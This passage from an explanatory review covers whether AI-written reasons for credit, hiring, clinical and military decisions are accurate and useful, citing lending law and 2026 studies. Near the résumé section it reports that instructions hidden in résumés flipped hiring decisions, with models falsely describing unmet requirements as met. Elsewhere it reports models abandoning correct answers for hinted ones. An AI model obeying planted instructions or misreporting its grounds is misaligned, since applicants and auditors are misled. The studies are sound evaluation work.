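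Lenders still have a legal duty to give accurate reasons. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, points out that the withdrawals changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation. The commentary contains no exemption for AI, so the duty applies even when a lender's model is too complicated to explain. The withdrawals did remove the regulator's explicit statement of how the duty applies to such models, which applicants and state officials could have quoted to a lender.

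The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None of them concerns the notice, but the removal of the "effects test" does affect how applicants can use it. Under that test, a lender's policy could be discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. Without it, evidence about why a lender refused a particular person probably matters more, and the stated reasons are often the only such evidence the person has.

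Regulators and campaigners were still arguing about AI credit refusals in November 2026. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies for unfair lending practices. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Better Markets criticised the OCC, another federal bank regulator, for ignoring the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

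### Explanations of credit decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation gives European applicants a right to an explanation of automated decisions, in the form of "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what that phrase means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

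The Court ruled that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes closer to recourse than the American list of factors does, because it connects a change in the data to an outcome. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

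The EU's AI Act adds another right for people affected by high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. Article 86, quoted in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), entitles them to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right and most duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The data-protection right does not depend on that timetable.

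### A true reason that does not help

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 43% of income or who has less than 24 months of credit history. An applicant has 14 months of history and pays $1,920 of her $4,000 monthly income, or 48%, towards her debts. The lender's refusal notice lists only her debt ratio as a reason.

She spends her savings on paying off a car loan that costs her $320 a month. This lowers her ratio to 40%, but when she applies again two months later, the lender refuses her because she has only 16 months of history. If the first notice had named both problems, she would have known to wait ten months before reapplying. She could have kept her savings until then and continued her monthly car payments, which would have left less of the loan to pay off at the end. The lender would have refused her first application either way, but the stated reasons determine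 what she does with her savings and whether her next application has any chance.

If both rules contributed to the first refusal, the notice probably breaches Regulation B, since the lender must name a factor that triggers automatic refusal. But if the lender's software checks the debt ratio first and stops as soon as an applicant fails, her credit history played no part in the decision, and a notice that names only the debt ratio is accurate. Similarly, the commentary says that when a lender scores applications first and reviews them by hand afterwards, the reasons for refusing an applicant who fails at the scoring stage must come from that stage. A notice can therefore be lawful and accurate, and she could still correct her debt ratio, reapply and be refused because of her credit history.

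Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for:

RV(e) = 1 if and only if some y has D(y) = Allow and differs from x only in Δ

Here e is the explanation, x is the application, D is the decision rule and Δ is the set of cited facts that the applicant may change. The type of loan doesn't belong in Δ, for example, because changing it would mean applying for a different loan.

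A reason, in this framework, is a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the applicant's other facts are. The applicant above has two, {debt ratio} and {credit history}. Arunkumar V uses an established result in logic to show when an explanation gives recourse:

RV(e) = 1 if and only if Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

The cited facts that the applicant can change must include at least one from every independent reason for refusal. Logicians call such a set a hitting set. Citing only the debt ratio is not enough because it does not address the credit-history reason. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested could have revealed this by showing her that a debt ratio of 40% would have led to the same result.

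One correct reason is sometimes enough. Suppose the lender waives both rules for anyone with a co-signer, a second person who promises to repay the loan. Her two reasons are now {debt ratio, no co-signer} and {credit history, no co-signer}. A notice that gives either reason in full mentions the missing co-signer, and finding one would get both rules waived.

She can only lengthen her credit history by waiting. Arunkumar V also uses a stricter measure that excludes facts a person cannot reasonably be told to change, such as citizenship. If that measure excluded credit history too, no explanation could give her recourse, and the most useful thing to tell her would be that no change would help yet.

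### Testing the explanations of 20 language models

Arunkumar V tested how often language models' explanations give recourse, using three sets of US benefit rules (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four sets of rules for access to software. The study did not test credit models.

For each set of rules, Arunkumar V wrote a program that applied the rules exactly, and drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one. Twenty language models then explained denials from the resulting 420, producing 141,750 explanations under various prompts. A separate language model call extracted the facts that each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the denial.

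In one case, a family that applied for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation, but did not mention the home. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again.

Such failures are predictable from the rules alone. In six of the seven systems, for 95–100% of denials with two or more independent reasons, no single correct reason would have been enough. In the seventh, any one reason was always enough because the reasons shared a fact about the user's role.

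When a denial had several reasons, checking whether the explanation cited a true one did not show whether it gave the person recourse. Arunkumar V measured such checks by AUROC, the probability that a check ranks a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse above one that does not. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The check scored 0.93 for the smaller models on denials with a single reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models on denials with several. Of 17,859 explanations that covered at least one true reason in full, 37% left the person denied.

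The score of 0.49 follows largely from logic, so it is less damning than it looks. If two reasons have no facts in common, citing one of them correctly can't be enough, so a check for one correct reason has little to detect. Even an explanation that covered no reason in full gave recourse 48% of the time, about as often as one that fully covered a single reason (49%), because it could cite one fact from each of several reasons. The result matters because many audits check whether the stated reason is true. Arunkumar V found the same problem when using language models as judges. Their ratings of whether the reasons were true barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. The strongest judge, GPT-6 Luna, had an AUROC of 0.97 when it instead rated whether acting on the explanation would work.

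### How much do stronger models help?

The strongest models avoid most of these failures. When a denial had several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse in 92–99% of cases, compared with 23–70% for the open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. This is good evidence that incomplete reasons are not an unavoidable fault of language models.

The five frontier models still had trouble with complicated cases. When there were four or more independent reasons, they gave recourse in 84% of cases on average, and the weakest model did so in 76%. Arunkumar V reran three of the five with more reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

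Access to the rules may matter as much as the choice of model. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 97% of cases when it had the rules and 58% when it saw only the request and the decision. In public housing cases, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. If a lender or agency asked a language model to write a letter about a decision without giving it the rules, the model would have to guess them.

Asking for every applicable rule also raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that started below 90%. The explanations became longer and, in most of the small models, included more irrelevant facts. Asking three open models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference.

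These rates are also optimistic because the measure counts an explanation as successful if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never proposes. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice as written succeeded in 8–56% of cases, while recourse validity ranged from 37% to 95%.

### Would the result hold for lending?

The study's figures don't measure rates of harm, even for benefits, because no real applicant acted on any of the advice. Arunkumar V also gave every combination of facts equal weight, so the cases do not resemble the real population of applicants. With this weighting, about 70% of the food-assistance denials had two or more reasons, but the share among real applicants could be very different. One author checked a sample of the extracted facts by hand.

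Many lenders add up points instead of applying separate rules, so one strong factor can make up for the others. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and an applicant has 570. She could gain at most 40 points by reducing her debts, 50 by lengthening her credit history and 20 by opening a checking account. A notice that cites only her debts gives her recourse, because reducing them could take her to 610. So does a notice that cites only her credit history, but one that cites only the lack of a checking account does not, because opening one would take her to 590 at most.

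In the hitting-set framework, this applicant has one reason for refusal, {debts, credit history}, because she cannot pass if both stay as they are. A points system often produces overlapping reasons like this, which makes a single cited factor more useful than it was under most of the benefit rules. Arunkumar V also cites user studies in which lists of factors helped people obtain recourse as often as explicit advice about what to change, although each refusal in those studies had only one reason.

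Even so, an American notice may omit how far the applicant's debts have to fall, and lenders can combine a points system with automatic refusals. The danger is greatest where several automatic rules apply at once. Data on repeat applications could show how often that happens to real borrowers.

### Loan explanations that get the direction wrong

An incomplete reason wastes the applicant's effort, and a reason that reverses a factor's effect can make her position worse. Van den Bulck and colleagues found many such reversals in AI-written explanations of loan refusals.

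The researchers trained a model on 800 loan applications from 1970s Germany, ran it on another 200, and selected 100 of those it refused. For each, they used the SHAP method described earlier to identify the three inputs that most influenced the score and whether each had helped or harmed the applicant. They then gave these results and the applicant's details to five language models, each of which wrote an explanation for the applicant. The table shows the share of inputs that each language model correctly described as helping or harming the applicant, and the share it ranked in the correct order of importance.

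| Model | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Many of the errors involved facts that sounded bad but had helped the applicant. In this dataset, having no checking account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" improved the applicant's score. GPT-4o mini never described these facts correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. They studied four datasets, which also covered education and employment. Across these, 86% of the errors about whether a fact helped or hurt presented a helpful fact as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

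An applicant who is wrongly told that lacking a checking account counted against her might open one, which would lower her score. She would have no reason to doubt the explanation, because it agrees with common sense. An American notice that listed only "checking account" would hide the error completely, because the lender need not say whether having or lacking an account counted against her.

GPT-4o mini misidentified the top factor in loan refusals more often for women than for men. It tended to rank the checking account first, even when SHAP ranked another factor first. The checking account was SHAP's top factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model identified the top factor correctly for 90% of the men and 65% of the women.

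These results measure agreement with SHAP, which Hwang and colleagues showed can change from run to run. A narrative could match SHAP perfectly and still misrepresent the model being explained. But the language models were given the SHAP results, so the reversed directions were copying errors, whether or not those results were accurate. The two strongest language models made few of these errors.

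### Errors in AI-written financial research

A mistake in a research report can affect more people than a misleading loan letter, because many investors may rely on the same report. In *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 19 language models could find and repair errors in Chinese financial research. They studied the mistakes that language models make in such texts, then planted one to three similar errors of terminology, fact or logic in each of a set of long documents. A model had to find the faulty sentences, explain what was wrong and write a correction.

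The models were poor at finding the errors, averaging 40.0 out of 100 for facts, 21.5 for logic and 20.6 for terminology on a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A firm that used one of these models to proofread another's report would miss many mistakes or spend much of its time on false alarms. Logical errors are particularly relevant here because they affect the steps from the evidence to the recommendation, and a reader who checks only the figures will miss them.

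Zhu and colleagues also conclude that models can explain errors but struggle to correct them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that models struggle to find errors. Average scores for corrections are 10 to 24 points lower than those for explanations, but each average combines a grade from language-model judges with two measures of similarity to a reference text. The judges' grades are almost identical for explanations and corrections (62.8 and 62.2 for logic, for example). The gap comes from the similarity measures, which can give a valid correction a low score because its wording differs from the reference.

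The 19 models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the effects of unnoticed errors, so their results can't show how often such errors change an analyst's recommendation or an investor's decision.

### Do lenders and borrowers prefer better reasons or better decisions?

An experiment testing how loan officers respond to explanations would need to vary the reasons while keeping the advice the same, as Mishra and colleagues did with used-car prices. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) asked loan professionals and consumers to compare two sets of explanations, but the decisions being explained could also differ.

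Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide on US mortgage applications and explain its decisions. Further training adjusted the tone of its messages to consumers. Three loan professionals, each with at least 14 years of experience, then compared the original and trained models' explanations for ten applications each. They preferred the trained model's explanations in 24 of 30 comparisons. On average, they rated the relevance of the risks it cited 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the original.

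The largest gain, however, from 2.2 to 3.9, was in how well the explanation fitted a suitable decision for the application. The trained model matched the real lender's decision in 84.5% of test cases and the original model in 62.7%, so they disagreed in at least 21.8% of cases. In the example Cheng and colleagues print, the original model approves a loan that the trained model and the real lender both refuse. An expert who preferred the trained model's explanation in such a case may have done so only because they thought its decision was right.

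The consumer results have the same problem. After exclusions, 108 people made 536 comparisons and preferred the trained model's message in 78% of them. They rated it higher for clarity, fairness and trustworthiness, and satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.45 out of 5. But the published accuracy figures imply that the original model approved about 59% of test applications in its consumer messages and the trained one about 88%. So in at least 29% of cases, one message approved the loan and the other refused it. Participants chose the message they would prefer to receive, and most people would rather receive an approval.

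The training for tone seems to have caused part of this difference. Cheng and colleagues designed it to change only the style of the messages, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 82.5%. But the share of applications approved rose from about 75% to 88%, and among those that real lenders had refused, it roughly doubled, from three in ten to six in ten. Accuracy changed little because the additional correct approvals nearly offset the additional wrong ones. A lender that adopted this model for its politer letters would also be lending more leniently.

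## What can an auditor learn from a recorded rationale?

Loan professionals who compare two explanations of the same application can see where the decisions differ. But a bank examiner, coroner or other auditor usually reviews the file months later, when it contains only one decision and one set of reasons.

Suppose the auditor reads "Admit" in the pneumonia patient's file, with a CURB-65 score of 2 for her age and urea. The auditor may want to know whether admission was the right decision, whether the stated reasons support it, or whether those reasons determined the recommendation. These questions can have different answers. For example, the nurse's remark "probably for admission" might have influenced the system even though admission was right and the patient's age and urea justified it.

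| Audit question | What the rationale shows by itself | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision right? | Very little | The full record, the rules in force and what happened next |
| Do the stated reasons support it? | Whether the argument holds if its facts are true | The inputs and sources as they stood at the time |
| Did those reasons determine it? | Nothing reliable | The same model version, the complete input and repeat runs |

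A stored rationale is most useful for checking whether the stated reasons support the recommendation. The auditor can tell from the text alone that two points are enough for admission under the hospital's rule. To confirm the points, the auditor needs the chart as it stood when the system read it. If the laboratory later corrected the urea from 9.1 to 6.1, an accurate rationale would look false when compared with today's chart.

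The auditor also needs to know what evidence the system could not access. Tallam (2026), in *Partial Evidence Bench*, describes business AI agents whose access controls work correctly but whose answers appear complete even when the user is not authorized to open some of the relevant evidence. A hospital system without access to a patient's psychiatric notes could write a rationale that appears complete but ignores them. A log of the documents the system searched, and of those it could not open, would show the auditor that it had not read the notes.

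Rerunning the model with altered inputs can reveal what determined a recommendation. To do this, an auditor needs the exact model version, its settings, the documents it retrieved and any instructions that the hospital's software added to the record. The auditor also needs to run the unaltered input several times as a baseline. A supplier may withdraw the model before anyone complains, so a hospital would do better to run these tests on a sample of decisions while the model is still available.

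### Two measures of whether the cited facts mattered

Researchers commonly score such tests in two ways. Let s(x) be the score a model gives its recommendation when its input is the whole case x, and let R be the facts that the rationale cites.

Sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the model is given only the cited facts, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model is given everything except the cited facts, so a high value is good. The deletion test on clinical concepts was similar to comprehensiveness, but it removed one concept at a time.

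Suppose a model gives admission a score of 0.9. One rationale cites only fact A and another cites only fact C.

| Cited fact | Score with it alone | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The rationale that cites A does better on sufficiency, because A alone is enough to produce the full score. The one that cites C does better on comprehensiveness, because removing C lowers the score. Removing A does not, because other facts can replace it.

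Something else in the record must count against admission, since A scores 0.9 alone but only 0.7 alongside everything except C. But Shanklin and colleagues proved that the two measures can rank sets of facts in opposite orders even when adding a fact never lowers the score. Their example has four facts, with scores scaled so that the whole case scores 1. Facts 2 and 3 alone score 0.35, and the case without them scores 0.25. Facts 3 and 4 alone score 0.30, and the case without them scores 0.05. The first pair does better on sufficiency (0.65 against 0.70, where lower is better), and the second does better on comprehensiveness (0.95 against 0.75, where higher is better).

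Both measures need a numerical score, and a language model may return only text. An auditor can instead use the share of repeat runs that recommend admission, but estimating it precisely takes many runs. If the true shares for two versions are 0.9 and 0.7, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.12 with 20 runs of each version, so the auditor could easily miss the difference. With 100 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

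### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree because an explanation often leaves its claim about the model's behaviour unstated. A list of facts might mean that the recommendation depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. A researcher can measure both claims perfectly and still get opposite rankings. Shanklin and colleagues therefore reject the view that the measures are imperfect estimates of the same quantity, which better measurement would bring together. They also reject the view that researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness, because they think researchers agree that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour.

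Rewriting eight published measures in a common form shows that they differ in the claim they test, the altered inputs they use to test it, and how they combine the results into one number.

An auditor therefore has to choose a measure that suits the purpose of the audit. Comprehensiveness is the closer fit for a coroner who wants to know whether a false respiratory rate changed the recommendation, because that is a question about dependence. A hospital that wants to know whether the system would still admit a patient on her age and urea alone should look at sufficiency. A supplier's report that its explanations are "92% faithful" means little unless the supplier also states what claim the figure supports.

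The analysis covers numerical importance scores and selected facts. Free text must first be converted into a list of facts, which can introduce errors. The measures also compare only inputs and outputs, so they do not directly show the computation in between.

### How one bank proposed to choose the reasons for a refusal

Shanklin and colleagues applied their argument to a procedure for writing adverse action notices. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed the procedure, and the bank later applied to patent it.

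The procedure groups related data, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the refused applicant with an approved applicant's profile. Starting from the approved profile, it switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. The result depends on the order of the switches, so the procedure averages over every possible order. The factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

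The choice of approved profile affects which factors rank highest. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies a profile near the approval boundary. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application and show the applicant where she fell short. Comparing her with someone who only just passed does this better than comparing her with an ideal borrower. The bank's procedure allows a profile near the boundary, but its published illustration used a favourable one, set at the 75th percentile of each input. The regulator's commentary only partly supports a profile near the boundary, since just one of its two example methods compares the applicant with those who only just passed.

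The setting does not determine how to divide an effect among factors that produce it together. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. When the factors are added one at a time, credit history comes after credit use in half of the possible orders and is assigned the whole 4. In the other half it is assigned nothing, so its average is 2, and the same is true of credit use. A notice with two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries.

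Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. If she needs a drop of 3.5 to qualify, correcting the late payments would not be enough. She would have to correct both named factors, even though correcting the credit-use figure alone would have been enough.

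Ranking factors by what each would achieve alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule and leave the procedure's other choices for future work. For a bank examiner's purposes, the file should therefore record the comparison profile and the method of dividing joint effects. Without them, nobody can tell whether an omitted factor had a small effect or was credited with only half of a large one.

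### High scores for fragments that a lawyer could not use

Good scores on both measures do not show that the cited text supports the decision. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, using 3,146 cases split evenly between violations and non-violations. They then used two methods to extract the passages that most affected its predictions.

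A legal expert read only the passages that two methods had extracted from ten cases. The expert judged whether the passages supported a finding of violation, and whether they gave enough information to reach one. The passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases for one method and in seven for the other. Many were scraps such as "000.8. on 28" or "stated that, based". Another expert's hand-picked passages were far more adequate. They were whole paragraphs that kept the order of events.

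The method that failed seven times had the best scores of any tested on normalised versions of the two measures, where higher is better. It scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen text. The method searches for passages that do well on these measures, which makes its scores less impressive. When Namazov and colleagues tested the methods by deleting the extracted words and retraining the classifier, the other method did better.

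The scraps could mean that the classifier relied on cues with no legal meaning, or that the methods cut useful sentences into pieces. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct. Its finding is also based on only one expert and ten cases, although four legal experts developed the guidelines. The classifier was an older kind of model that does not write reasons. A language model would write fluent sentences instead of scraps, but this would make the rationale easier to read, not more faithful.

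### How often do reviewers notice a bad rationale?

Another problem is that reviewers may accept fluent text. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) tested reviewers on records of debates in which copies of one language model argue about whether a claim is true. Shin calls reasoning "faithful" when the supplied evidence supports it, so the test does not address what determined the answer.

Human reviewers identified none of the 15 records that Shin expected to be unfaithful. Six language models given the same records identified an average of six, and the best model identified nine.

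This result is weak evidence about how reviewers perform in general. A score of zero out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of nearly 20%. Shin chose records that a theory of debate predicts will be unfaithful, so a reviewer who accepted one may sometimes have been right. The test also didn't measure false alarms, so a model that rejected every record would have scored 15 out of 15. Most of the AI reviewers were models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

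Agreement among the human raters was also close to chance. In one group, ten people rated 30 records about general-knowledge claims, and in another, three people rated 200 records about scientific claims. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, neither group scored above 0.018. In the second group, all three raters gave the same score to only 4.5% of records. Two people took part in both groups, and their average ratings differed between the groups by 0.8 and 1.4 points on a five-point scale.

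One rater in the first group flagged an unsupported claim in every record, while another flagged one in only 5% of records. The zero may therefore describe the group's combined verdict, not each member's opinion. The raters had no specialised training, so professional auditors with a clear standard might agree more often. But an organisation that asks staff to rate whether a rationale "seems well supported" should first check whether two of them give the same rationale the same rating.

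The debates show why checking decisions is not enough. On 300 scientific claims, one debate format kept 88% of the accuracy GPT-4o achieved by answering directly, but the score for how well the evidence supported its reasoning fell by 43%. In another format, the copies decided by majority vote. Accuracy was 54%, compared with 59% for direct answers, but the support score fell almost to zero because the output was only a short verdict. If a company stores only the result of such a vote, its auditor has no argument to examine.

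### Incomplete reasons for correct decisions

A reviewer can also miss a step that the rationale leaves out. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tests this with four families of tasks in which a model must apply a set of rules to the facts of a case and justify its decision. It concludes that a correct answer can conceal an incomplete justification, and that existing evaluators struggle to recognise the failure in such cases.

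Suppose a model must apply the debt-ratio and credit-history rules from the earlier loan example. It approves an applicant who meets both, but its rationale mentions only her debt ratio. The approval is right and the stated reason is true, but nothing in the file shows that the model checked her credit history. If it didn't, it may wrongly approve the next applicant. An auditor would notice the omission by checking the rationale against each rule, but would probably miss it by starting from the correct decision and asking whether the reasons sound sensible.

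Reward models, which score a language model's responses during training or selection, assessed answers better when they learned from complete justifications than from correct outcomes alone. This suggests that a reviewer taught to look for the missing steps can detect them. However, the tasks in *RGDT-Bench* supply all the inputs as text, while a real auditor may have to find the relevant facts across scanned documents and earlier conversations.

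An audit's findings can also depend on the strength of the AI reviewer. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had one language model audit the reasoning of others without access to the correct answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to tell good criticism from bad. The stronger GPT-5.2 classified many of the same responses as giving in to pressure. An audit that uses a single AI judge can therefore give false assurance.

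### Comparing stated assessments with the résumé

Hiring offers a direct test, because an auditor can check a system's statements about a candidate against the résumé. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and gave them to four open-weight language models. They started with candidates who met every requirement, then removed the evidence for some qualifications or added evidence for others.

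When the models had to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the cases where evidence had been removed from a résumé, and MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. Nobody had tried to manipulate these assessments, so similar errors could occur in ordinary hiring records. Some of the edits may have been less clear-cut than the researchers intended, since human experts agreed with the intended ranking of the edited and original résumés in only 80% of 186 judgements.

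Roy and colleagues also examined attempts to override a decision, either by a user without the authority or through instructions hidden in a résumé. They compared 2,191 pairs of runs, each pair consisting of one run with such an attempt and one without. In every pair, the decision without the attempt was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attempts reversed 93 decisions, and all 93 had new problems in their justifications. In one case, the model changed "reject" to "shortlist" and described an unmet requirement as met. Of the 2,098 unchanged decisions, eight had new problems in their justifications.

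The study's design makes the figure of 93 out of 93 almost a logical necessity. The résumé and the hiring rules were the same in both runs, and the attacker could not waive a rule, so if the ordinary decision was right, the reversed one could have no accurate justification. The result is still useful to an auditor because it means that a manipulated decision should conflict with the résumé or the rules somewhere. An auditor needs the original résumé to find that conflict. The study also compared the manipulated run with an unmanipulated one, which an employer would not normally have on file.

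Authorised exceptions create a similar difficulty. If a manager with the proper authority waives a degree requirement, the record should show that the manager waived it, not that the candidate has a degree. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend separate entries for the source evidence, the assessment of each qualification, any authorised exception and the final decision. They did not test whether such records help people find errors. Their checks compare the stated reasons with the résumé and the rules, but do not establish what caused a model's decision.

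### Is a sound argument useful if it was not the cause?

Wang would not accept such rationales as explanations of decisions without stronger evidence. The paper concerns AI explanations of people's choices, but the argument also applies to a model's explanation of its own output, because in both cases a system may produce a persuasive explanation from the outcome alone. Wang argues that anyone claiming to explain a decision must specify what they are explaining, provide evidence suited to it, rule out weaker alternatives and limit the claim to the cases tested.

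One weaker alternative is a model that sees the decision and then invents reasons for it. An auditor could test for this by giving a different model the pneumonia patient's record and the word "Admit", and asking it to write a rationale. If reviewers find that text as convincing as the original, their approval is no evidence that the original describes what led the system to its recommendation. Wang still says language models can produce plausible reasons and hypotheses worth testing. If so, a stored rationale can at least suggest which facts to alter in a rerun.

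The opposing view is that an auditor can check an argument without knowing where it came from. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how its author found it. Likewise, the pneumonia patient's age and urea justify admission even if the system recommended it because of the nurse's remark.

Chang and Geng's experiment gives this view some support. They gave language models 500 school-level mathematics problems with a confident but wrong hint. Some models worked out the correct answer and then replaced it with the hinted one. An auditor then checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B was right on 96.2% of problems without hints and 90.2% with them, and recovered to 96.6% after the audit. Some of that recovery may have come from the second attempt, since the baseline was a single unaudited pass. Forceful criticism led GPT-3.5 to abandon more correct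 answers with no gain in accuracy.

School mathematics suits this kind of audit because valid steps lead to one answer. In many clinical decisions, however, a competent writer could defend either choice. For example, an auditor who read a sound argument for transfusing the heart-failure patient described earlier would learn that the decision was defensible, but little about why the system made it.

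Sound arguments can also hide discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses every woman whose debt ratio exceeds 43% but waives the limit for men. Each woman's denial letter cites her true debt ratio and a real rule, so it passes a check of its facts and logic. The auditor would discover the practice only by comparing the women's files with the men's, or by changing the applicant's sex and running the system again. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress required denial notices partly because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state the basis for a refusal. The notices can have this effect only if the stated basis is the real one.

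A checkable argument is therefore most useful where the rules leave little discretion and the dispute concerns a single decision. A simple test is to ask the system to argue for the opposite decision from the same record. If that argument contains a false fact or breaks a rule, the recorded argument helps justify the decision. If both arguments are factually accurate and follow the rules, the auditor needs to rerun the case or compare it with others to learn why the system made its decision.

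## What do stated reasons and intelligence do in military decision support?

An investigator reviewing an air strike asks much the same questions as a bank examiner, but most of the file is secret. The facts also matter legally in their own right, because the law of war requires an attacker to check them before striking.

### What a commander receives

The best-known military system that helps to nominate targets is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Maven combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence, and the US military used it to generate and rank targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In a nomination, the target is the recommendation, and the supporting evidence is the intelligence about the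 site, such as its classification in a database, recent images of it and the date someone last checked it. The rationale may be only a label, such as "naval facility".

Other systems propose a course of action, which is a plan for what a force should do next. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a US programme that uses language models to draft operational plans and orders and test them in simulated conflicts. Recommending a plan requires more argument than recommending a target, because a commander has to know why one option is better than another.

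Language models can also work earlier in the targeting process. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. A commander might therefore never see the text that drew attention to a site.

### Why the supporting facts have legal weight

Under the customary laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

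Whether a building is a military objective depends partly on its use. A barracks that becomes a school loses that status unless something else makes it a military objective. A database entry that was true in 2013 can therefore be false in 2026, so the age of the evidence matters as much as its original accuracy.

How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew under fire has seconds, while planners who put a fixed building on a target list before a war may have weeks. Investigators generally judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, and the recorded evidence helps establish what information that was. If the file contained a warning that the intelligence was old, a commander who approved the strike can't easily claim that nobody could have known.

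### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Weapons analysts identified them as US Tomahawks. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media said at least 168 children and 14 teachers died.

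Satellite images from 2013 show the school inside a military compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. Human Rights Watch cites a report that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg. Many outlets have repeated those two reports, so there appears to be more evidence than there is.

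CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets flagged intelligence that needed rechecking, and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, which one source called "obviously old info," was more than ten years old because analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first.

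Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's investigation, emphasized the software more. Some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon has teams that assess the risk to civilians, but nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to CNN.

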